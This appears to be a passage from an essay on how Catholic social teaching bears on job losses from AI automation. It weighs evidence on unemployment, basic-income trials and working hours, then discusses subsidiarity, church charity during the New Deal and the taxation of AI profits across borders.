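The daily averages are similar because two effects cancel out. Unemployed people enjoyed almost every activity less than employees did, including meals, television and seeing friends. But employees spent an average of nearly six hours a day at work, which they enjoyed about as little as commuting, while the unemployed could spend that time on things they liked better. On Sundays, when few employees were working, they felt better than the unemployed.

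Compared with employees, the unemployed spent 68 more minutes a day on housework, 59 more watching television and 49 more with other people. They spent twice as long looking after children, the only activity they enjoyed more than employees did. But only 11.5% of them volunteered at least once a month, compared with 16.7% of employees, which is a problem for anyone who expects volunteering to replace jobs without much effort to organise it.

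A textbook economist could cite the daily ratings to show that people prefer their free time to work, while a Catholic could cite the life satisfaction scores to suggest that people want more from life than pleasant hours. Neither should rely on this study too much. The unemployed had less than a third of the employees' household income, which must explain some of the gap in life satisfaction. Only 15% of the unemployed people the researchers approached took part, and only 8% of the others they contacted were full-time employees who agreed to take part. However, Hoang and Knabe also found in British data that unemployed people enjoyed their days more than employed people, on average.

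### Retiring from unemployment

People who enjoy their days may still rate their lives badly if they think they ought to have a job. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) tests this by studying unemployed men who retire. They still have no job, their free time stays the same, and their income usually changes little, but nobody expects them to work any more.

Hetschko and colleagues used a German survey that interviewed the same people every year from 1984 to 2009. Among 696 people who retired after long-term unemployment, average life satisfaction rose from 6.12 to 6.47 on a ten-point scale. Among 2,115 who retired from a job, it barely changed, from 7.17 to 7.16. After adjusting for health, income and other changes, the researchers found a clear gain for unemployed men but a weaker and less consistent one for women. They also found a larger gain among people whose retirement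 was imposed from outside, so the result does not depend on people retiring when they felt ready.

People who retired from a job are as important as those who retired from unemployment. If income and free time could not replace work, people who left their jobs should have become less satisfied, and on average they did not. Many people's satisfaction did change, with 31% becoming more satisfied and 31% less. But a Catholic who thinks paid work is necessary for everyone has to explain why so many people do well after giving it up.

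Hetschko and colleagues conclude that unemployment does lasting harm because it breaks a social norm, and that losing a timetable or colleagues matters little in the long run. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because retirement also ends job applications, rejections and appointments at the employment office. They did adjust for job search, and people who had still been looking for work seemed to gain more when they retired, though that estimate is imprecise. Most of these retirees were also around sixty and had worked for decades, so their contentment is weak evidence about the man in Francis's example, whom the state pensions off at 35.

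Other studies support the view that norms matter. The economist Andrew Clark found in British data that the gap in well-being between employed and unemployed people was smaller in regions with high unemployment. Stutzer and Lalive found a larger gap in parts of Switzerland where more people voted to cut unemployment benefits in a referendum. Unemployed people apparently suffer more when their neighbours disapprove of living on benefits.

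If part of the harm of unemployment comes from the belief that healthy adults ought to work, the popes could make it more painful by preaching that work is "a requirement of the human condition." Leo XIV's insistence that nobody has to earn dignity should reduce this risk, but parishioners may better remember the message that work is required.

A Catholic could reply that a norm can reflect a real good. Parents who neglect their children feel ashamed partly because others disapprove, but the children need care whether or not anyone disapproves. People might likewise expect each other to work because working is good for them. The retirement study cannot rule this out, but it does show that some of the harm of unemployment goes away when people are no longer expected to work, even if they haven't found a job.

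### What people do with a basic income

The basic-income trials tested whether people work less, or live differently, when they receive money with no obligation to work. The organisation OpenResearch ran the largest recent trial in the United States, in Texas and Illinois. In Germany, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen and the research institute DIW Berlin ran the Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen. The Finnish government ran a trial in 2017 and 2018.

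| | United States | Germany | Finland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipients | 1,000 people on low incomes, aged 21 to 40 | 122 people living alone, aged 21 to 40 | 2,000 unemployed people, aged 25 to 58 |
| Payment | $1,000 a month for three years | €1,200 a month for three years | €560 a month for two years |
| Effect on work | One to two hours less a week | None; both groups averaged about 40 hours | No clear change in the first year |
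| Effect on well-being | Less stress at first, but no lasting gain in mental health | Higher life satisfaction and better mental health | Higher life satisfaction, but few people answered the survey |

In the American trial, a comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, first estimated that the larger payment reduced labour market participation by 2 percentage points, and later revised this to 3.9. Recipients' partners also worked fewer hours. Leisure increased more than any other use of recipients' time. Kelly would count some of that as a gain, but it gives little support to Ward's expectation that people who worked less would mostly care for relatives or volunteer. Recipients did not end up in better jobs either, which is disappointing for anyone who hoped a basic income would force employers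 to improve their offers. But the larger payment helped only 1,000 people across two states to refuse bad work, so few employers had any reason to change.

The German recipients kept working full time, although a frugal person could have lived on the payment. DIW reported in 2025 that they slept more, saw more of their friends and saved a large part of the money. The result seems to support the papal view that people want to work, but the recipients knew that the payments would stop after three years, so giving up a career would have been rash. The group was also small, and everyone in it had volunteered.

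The Finnish trial provides a different kind of evidence because its recipients were already unemployed. The basic income was about as large as the benefit it replaced, but it came without conditions, and people kept it if they found work. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2022) found no significant change in employment in the first year. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group, but the government had meanwhile tightened the rules for other unemployed people, so the cause is unclear.

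In a telephone survey near the end of the Finnish experiment, recipients rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10 and the comparison group at 6.8. Only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered, so the difference may be misleading. If it is real, recipients became more satisfied even though their basic payment was no larger and they worked hardly any more. The most likely reason would be that officials had stopped checking on them. Some of the damage that unemployment does to what Leo XIV calls social dignity would then come from the benefits office's checks.

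A trial in Kenya came closer to paying a whole society. The charity GiveDirectly gave every adult in some villages about $22 a month and promised to continue for 12 years. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) found that after two years recipients worked about as much as before, though some had left wage labour to run their own businesses. They still had a strong reason to work, since the payment was far too small to live on comfortably.

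These trials show that payments of this size do not lead most people to stop working, at least for a few years. Because none of the trials removed anyone's job, they can't show how people would live if their jobs disappeared.

### How much paid work is enough

If paid work has benefits that money can't replace, people may not need much of it to get them. *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, 2019) followed more than 70,000 British adults between 2009 and 2018. When people without a job started one of up to eight hours a week, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30% on average. Longer hours brought no clear further improvement.

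The researchers did not assign these jobs at random, so people may have taken them because they were already feeling better. If the finding holds, it strengthens the case for sharing scarce work by creating many small jobs rather than trying to preserve a few full-time ones. An economy with only a quarter of today's working hours could still give nearly everyone a day's paid work a week, although they would need other income to live on.

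### When the neighbours have no jobs either

Nearly all this evidence comes from places where most other adults worked, and that could bias it in either direction.

Evidence from unemployed people may exaggerate the harm of a society with little paid work. An unemployed man whose friends all have jobs is ashamed when they ask what he does, and he has nobody to spend time with on weekdays. *Time as a Network Good* (Young and Lim, 2014) found that the mood of unemployed Americans improved at weekends by almost as much as that of workers. The unemployed had no job to take a break from, so they were probably glad that other people were free. If most people had no job, those without one would feel less ashamed and have more company.

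But the evidence may also understate the harm, because people without jobs often find a role helping people who have them. A retired woman who minds her grandchildren on weekdays is needed because their parents are at work. If software took the parents' jobs, they could look after the children themselves, and she might lose the part of her week that made retirement satisfying. Many volunteers also do things that employed people have no time to do. Mass automation would free everyone to help while reducing the need for help.

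Marienthal and the refugee camps are partial exceptions, since few people around the unemployed had jobs either. Joblessness was still miserable in both places, even for people in the camps who received extra money. This is evidence against the view that the harm would disappear if everyone were out of work. But both populations were poor, and neither had chosen its situation. They had also grown up expecting to work, and an expectation held for decades may persist after the jobs are gone.

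### A study that could settle more of it

Researchers could test the second part of the popes' prediction fairly cheaply by repeating the refugee-camp study with a fourth group, who would receive 450 taka a week unconditionally and could volunteer to do the same counting. If the volunteers gained as much as the paid workers, the benefit would come from doing something useful. If few volunteered, or those who did gained little, there would be more reason to think that people need an employer and a wage.

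The first part needs a much larger and longer study. The researchers could not take people's jobs away, so they would have to work in towns where automation had already closed the main employers. They could draw lots to divide these towns into three groups and guarantee every adult the chance of the same total income for twenty years, say $24,000 a year:

- In the first group of towns, everyone would simply receive the money.
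- In the second, everyone would receive it, and organisers would also invite people to do unpaid work that others in the town wanted done.
- In the third, everyone would receive $16,000 and could earn the other $8,000 by doing the same work as a job.

Some people in the third group would turn down the job and end up poorer, which would weaken the comparison. Paying people whether or not they came would avoid this problem, but the arrangement would then hardly be a job.

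To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, with the usual risks of error, the study would need about 1,570 people in each group if everyone's answers were independent. But people in the same town resemble each other. If 2% of the variation in well-being lay between towns and the researchers interviewed 200 people in each, they would need about five times as many people (1 + 199 × 0.02). That is about 7,800 people in 39 towns for each of the three groups, or 117 towns in total. With 1,000 adults per town, the payments would cost about $2.8 billion a year.

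The researchers should ask people both how they felt during the day and how satisfied they are with their lives, since the German results show that the answers can differ. They should also collect time sheets, as the team in Marienthal did, and ask each person's family and neighbours whether they rely on that person for anything. Otherwise they could not tell whether people who were content were also useful.

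If people in the first group of towns were doing as well as the others after ten years, the popes' prediction would look wrong. If the second and third groups did equally well, and both did better than the first, that would suggest people need ways to contribute but not paid jobs. If only the third group did clearly better, that would support those who defend jobs as such. Children born after the factories closed would be the most informative participants, because they would be the first to grow up without expecting to have a job.

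## Who should decide and provide: subsidiarity and the state

In the imagined study of 117 towns, researchers decide whether people get money, unpaid work or a job. Catholics disagree about who should decide this in a real town. Those who want governments to do less and those who want them to do more both appeal to subsidiarity, the principle that larger bodies should help smaller ones without replacing them.

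### What Pius XI wrote

Pius XI gave the principle of subsidiarity its classic form in paragraph 79 of *Quadragesimo Anno*. He called it gravely wrong to take from individuals what they can do by their own effort and give it to the community, and unjust to give a larger association what smaller ones can do. He wrote that social activity exists to help the members of society and must "never destroy and absorb them".

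In paragraph 78, Pius argued that this had become urgent because individualism had nearly destroyed the many kinds of associations that once organised much of social life, leaving only individuals and the state. He thought this was bad for the state too, because it had inherited all the associations' tasks and could not cope. In paragraph 80 he predicted that a government that left lesser matters to others would be more effective at its own work of "directing, watching, urging, restraining".

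Pius also conceded that, as conditions change, large associations must now do many things that small ones once did. His test is what the smaller body can accomplish, and a parish that fed ten families through a bad winter may be unable to feed nine hundred.

### A limit or a duty

Moreland (2017), in *The Pre-History of Subsidiarity*, cites the theologian Joseph Komonchak, who says subsidiarity has a negative side, which limits the state, and a positive side, which requires larger communities to enable and encourage people to act for themselves. Doing so may take money or legislation.

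Catholics who stress the limits subsidiarity places on the state put the burden of proof on the government. CAPP-USA, a lay organisation that promotes Catholic social teaching, says people may end up supporting a national solution but must never start with one. *Subsidiarity and a Free Society* sets subsidiarity against forms of welfare that deprive citizens of responsibility for themselves and their families.

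Catholics who stress the state's duty to act quote John XXIII, who wrote in *Mater et Magistra* of "insistent demands" that governments do more in the economy. Catholic Moral Theology's *Subsidiarity is a two sided coin* uses this passage to argue that government has a positive role and is more than a necessary evil.

Both readings have good support in Pius XI's text, but they differ in practice over when the state should act. A government that waits until a union or a charity has clearly failed may have little left to help, while one that acts early may replace a group that would have managed. Benedict XVI warned against both errors in *Caritas in Veritate*, writing that subsidiarity without solidarity leaves people to fend for themselves, and that solidarity without subsidiarity produces demeaning paternalism.

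### The "Social Assistance State"

Paragraph 48 of *Centesimus Annus* (1991) gives the limiting reading its best papal support. John Paul II accepted that welfare states had grown to remedy poverty "unworthy of the human person". But he thought some had gone too far, and he used their critics' name for them, the "Social Assistance State". When such a state intervenes directly and deprives society of its responsibility, he wrote, the result is "a loss of human energies", rising costs, and agencies guided more by bureaucratic thinking than by concern for the people they serve. He thought that neighbours usually understand needs best, and that refugees, the elderly and the sick need fraternal support as well as material care.

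This criticism fits a welfare office that questions a mother about her boyfriend before paying her rent. A basic income mostly escapes the complaint about bureaucracy because it needs few officials, but it does nothing about the deeper needs John Paul II had in mind, such as a lonely widow's need for company.

John Paul II wanted the state to stand in for other groups only briefly, so that it would not take over their functions for good. That reason is much weaker if jobs stay scarce. When no business in a town can pay 900 people a living wage, a government that supports them is not taking that function from anyone. The encyclical's wording still counts against making such support permanent.

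### Companies as the larger body

In paragraphs 71 and 72 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV treats private technology companies as a higher level of power alongside the state, whereas discussions of subsidiarity usually treat the state as the larger body that threatens smaller ones. He says in paragraph 109 that communities have a right to make choices and corrections, and in paragraph 153 he looks for solutions through intermediary communities (groups between the individual and the state, such as families, unions and parishes). In *Audience with members of the “Institut International des Sciences Administratives”* (August 2026), he told experts in public administration that major economic and technological players control these tools and that the state "struggles to regulate" them.

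Pius XI had seen a similar danger in finance. In paragraphs 105 and 106 he described an "economic dictatorship" by a few people who often managed other people's money, and who controlled credit so completely that nobody could "breathe against their will". He said they also fought for control of the state. He concluded in paragraph 110 that public authority had to bring this power under control. The pope who formulated subsidiarity therefore did not think it meant leaving markets alone.

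Leo's addition makes it harder to equate subsidiarity with less government. Suppose every school in a district relies on one company's tutoring software. If the education ministry sets no rules, the company, which is far larger than any school, decides how the software teaches and what it records about the pupils. Subsidiarity favours rules that let each school turn off a feature, have an error corrected, or take its records to another supplier, rather than letting the ministry make all these decisions.

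### A town whose main employer automates

Suppose a factory in a small town employs 1,000 people at €36,000 a year each. It replaces 900 of them with machines, which it rents from a foreign supplier for €16,000 a year for each job replaced. The workers lose €32.4 million a year in wages, of which €14.4 million goes to the supplier and €18 million to the factory's owners.

Four policies might help.

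| Policy | Who decides | Who pays | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A national payment of €12,000 a year to every adult | Parliament sets the amount, and families decide how to use it | National taxpayers | €10.8 million a year for the 900 |
| Public jobs at €24,000 a year, plus €6,000 for supervision and materials | The council, parishes and charities choose the work | National taxpayers | €27 million a year if all 900 take one |
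| Cutting 300 jobs a year for three years instead of 900 at once | The factory and the union | The factory's owners | €18 million in total |
| A trust that receives a third of the owners' savings for ten years | Trustees whom residents elect | The factory's owners | €6 million a year |

The national payment gives families the most freedom. The income of a couple who both worked at the factory would fall from €72,000 to €24,000, but they could use the payment to stay, retrain or move to a city. Many younger families might move, which could be good for them but would leave the parish and the football club with fewer members. The union would have no part in the decision. Local charities would get fewer requests for food and could spend more time visiting people.

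Public jobs would keep more families in the town and give its charities extra staff. But the scheme in Gramatneusiedl found posts for only 80 people, so finding useful posts for 900 might be impossible. The charities would also come to depend on the ministry, and a parish that employed 60 people on a government grant would have to think carefully before criticising the government.

The deal between the factory and the union comes closest to the cooperation between employers and workers that Pius XI wanted. The delay would let older workers retire and younger ones look for other jobs before the next round of cuts. But the union has to negotiate early, because a strike threat is much weaker once the machines are working. Deals made by the people closest to a decision also often leave out others it affects, in this case the café owner who sold the workers lunch and the teenagers who expected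 to work at the factory.

The trust could help these people too. If the trustees invested all the money at a real return of 4%, they would have about €72 million after ten years and could then spend €2.9 million a year indefinitely. That is less than a tenth of the lost wages, but it could pay for a shared workshop, a youth club and several parish projects without government grants. A law or the union contract would have to require the owners to contribute. If rivals bought the same machines, competition might wipe out the savings from automation long before the ten years were over.

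Catholics who stress the limit on the state would start with the union deal and the trust, and turn to national taxpayers only if these failed. Those who stress the state's duty to help would want Parliament to act before the machines arrived, by requiring the factory to negotiate and by funding an income for workers who lost their jobs.

The figures support the second view on money. Even if the owners gave up their whole saving, it would replace only 56% of the lost wages, because the rest goes to the supplier. The town can make many of the other decisions better, since its residents know who needs visiting and which buildings are worth repairing. Pius XI's test of what each body can do therefore implies that national taxpayers should provide most of the money and local groups should decide what work to organise. A ministry that pays will want control, but Parliament could restrain it by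 fixing the grants several years ahead with few conditions.

### Does public aid displace private help?

If public aid led churches and charities to stop their work, a town could lose help that a government can't easily replace. The New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Great Depression, is a good test of whether this happens because public aid grew so quickly. In 1926, American congregations spent over $150 million on things other than their own upkeep, while state and local governments spent about $60 million on charity. Between 1933 and 1939, public relief averaged about $2 billion a year.

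Gruber and Hungerman (2005), in *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd Out During the Great Depression*, collected records from six large Protestant denominations for 1929 to 1939. A deep slump could both attract relief and leave churchgoers with less to give. To isolate the effect of relief, they used the fact that states received more of it when their congressmen had served longer on the committee that controlled spending. When the committee's chairman, James Buchanan of Texas, died suddenly in 1937, relief in Texas fell by 15% the following year, compared with an average fall of 2.5% in other states.

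They estimated that each extra dollar of relief reduced church charity by about three cents. Because churches had much less to spend than the government, the total reduction was about 30% of their charitable spending, which explains nearly all of its decline after 1933. In total, about $14 billion of relief displaced roughly $385 million of church charity. Using a second method, based on limits to state borrowing, they estimated a reduction of about six cents per dollar.

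People who worry about displacement are right that the New Deal greatly reduced the churches' role, but poor people received far more than they lost. Gruber and Hungerman conclude that cutting public aid would reduce total help unless churches were many times more efficient than the government.

The evidence includes no Catholic churches because the Catholic Church published no comparable national data. The figures count foreign missions as charity but leave out volunteers' time, so the effect on local help may have been larger than measured. They also can't show whether parishioners who no longer had to feed the poor visited them more often or stopped visiting.

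Churches seem to spend more when governments cut welfare. Hungerman (2005) studied one denomination after Congress cut welfare for immigrants in 1996. According to Gruber and Hungerman, its churches spent between 20 and 38 cents more for every dollar of cuts. This response was much larger than in the 1930s, but it still replaced less than half of the money cut. Hungerman also studied United Methodist churches after an expansion of public benefits in 1991, and found that displacement occurred almost entirely in racially homogeneous communities.

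The Christian Century, by contrast, reports that private aid had "collapsed altogether" by 1931 and that churches pleaded for federal help. "Collapsed" is too strong for the six denominations, whose charitable spending per member stayed fairly steady until 1933, but steady spending was not enough when millions more people needed help. Arc reports that religious leaders recognised that the Depression had weakened their ability to care for people, and most of them supported the New Deal. Few thought the government was taking over work they could have managed alone.

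### Two Catholic answers

Free-market Catholics would point out that the factory town has 900 people who are used to factory work, and that these people most need another employer. High taxes and strict dismissal rules might keep one away. In the meantime, relatives and parishioners would know who was in trouble and could offer what Benedict XVI called "loving personal concern", in a passage that CAPP-USA quotes against the welfare state. People who are asked to help one another also keep some responsibility, which they might lose if an official arranged everything.

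This is a good answer in a hard transition, when new employers eventually come, but it works badly in a lasting shortage of jobs because most of the neighbours who were supposed to help would also be out of work. If the 900 workers had given 1% of their wages to parishes and charities, those groups would lose €324,000 a year just as more people asked them for help.

Social-democratic Catholics, who want the state to guarantee incomes and services within a market economy, think people should not have to rely on charity. If a parish fund pays a man's rent, he depends on the priest's goodwill to keep his home, and a legal right to support would remove that dependence. They can also cite paragraph 43 of *Centesimus Annus*, where John Paul II wrote that owning the means of production becomes illegitimate when owners use it to impede other people's work for profit that does not come from "the overall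 expansion of work and the wealth of society". An automated factory may increase wealth but reduce work, and John Paul II does not say whether its profit would then be legitimate.

This answer works only if a country has a capable government and willing taxpayers for decades. India's budget ceilings show how a legal right can shrink when money runs short. Agencies can also become as unhelpful as John Paul II feared, although local control would reduce that risk.

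The two groups could agree on temporary national support that local bodies help to run. They would still disagree about whether it should become permanent and whether the law should force the factory to negotiate or pay. Subsidiarity alone cannot settle these prudential judgements, because they depend on whether new employers come and whether smaller bodies can cope.

### When the profits are in another country

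The factory's payments to its supplier leave the country as well as the town. Under the usual tax rules, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has an office or some other fixed base there.

Suppose the government used to collect 30% of the workers' wages in taxes and social contributions, and that it taxes company profits at 25%. Each year it loses €9.7 million from the lost wages and gains €4.5 million from the factory's higher profits, so it has €5.2 million less to spend while 900 people need support. If half of the supplier's rental income is profit, taxing that profit at 25% would bring in another €1.8 million, but the supplier's home country has the right to tax it.

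The problem is worse for a country that sells services abroad. If an American bank closes a call centre in Manila and has an American company's AI system answer its customers, the Philippines loses the wages and the taxes on them, but the bank, the AI company and the customers are all elsewhere. A tax on the use of AI could raise money in the factory's country, where the machines operate, but a Philippine tax of this kind would raise nothing from the bank.

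International efforts to share tax revenue have mostly tried to direct it to the countries where companies' customers or users are. France began taxing large digital companies' revenue from French users in 2019, and the United States threatened tariffs in response. In 2021 more than 130 countries endorsed a plan to divide part of the largest multinationals' taxable profits this way, but the treaty it required stalled. Even if the plan had succeeded, it would have done little for the workers in Manila, because their customers were American.

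Leo XIV (2026) warned Catholic legislators on 21 August 2026 that AI could make poorer nations increasingly reliant on wealthier ones (*Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*). He asked them to be vigilant "lest innovation become another vehicle for ideological or economic colonialism". He wanted strong laws and independent oversight at local, national and international levels, open discussion of the ethics built into AI systems, and shared standards of social justice. He did not mention a tax, a fund or a treaty.

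Gioino (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV on AI’s new ‘form of domination’*, contrasts this appeal with President Trump's efforts to loosen federal AI rules. She also quotes the political consultant Christopher Hale, who saw the speech as a restatement of the encyclical. The oversight Leo asks for could help a Philippine school that does not want a foreign company to decide what its pupils learn, but it would not replace the call-centre workers' income.

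Pius XI came somewhat closer to addressing the financial problem. In paragraph 109 he condemned an international finance "whose country is where profit is", and in paragraph 89 he asked nations to cooperate through pacts and institutions. His principle of subsidiarity supports such a pact because the Philippines cannot tax the gains by itself.

A treaty could give each country a share of the revenue from the largest AI companies, based partly on the jobs it had lost to automation, and let that country decide how to spend the money. This would not require a distant world authority with its own taxes and officials, which free-market Catholics could reasonably fear. Measuring the job losses would be difficult, because a call centre may also close for other reasons.

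Foreign aid could provide the same amount, but donors can attach conditions or stop paying. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society notes that people now often use subsidiarity to criticise Western governments that demand subordination in return for aid. Subsidiarity therefore favours a treaty right over aid, but a treaty would require the United States to give up revenue it can now keep. India or Brazil might get the United States to negotiate by restricting AI companies' access to their large markets, but a small country acting alone would have little to bargain with.
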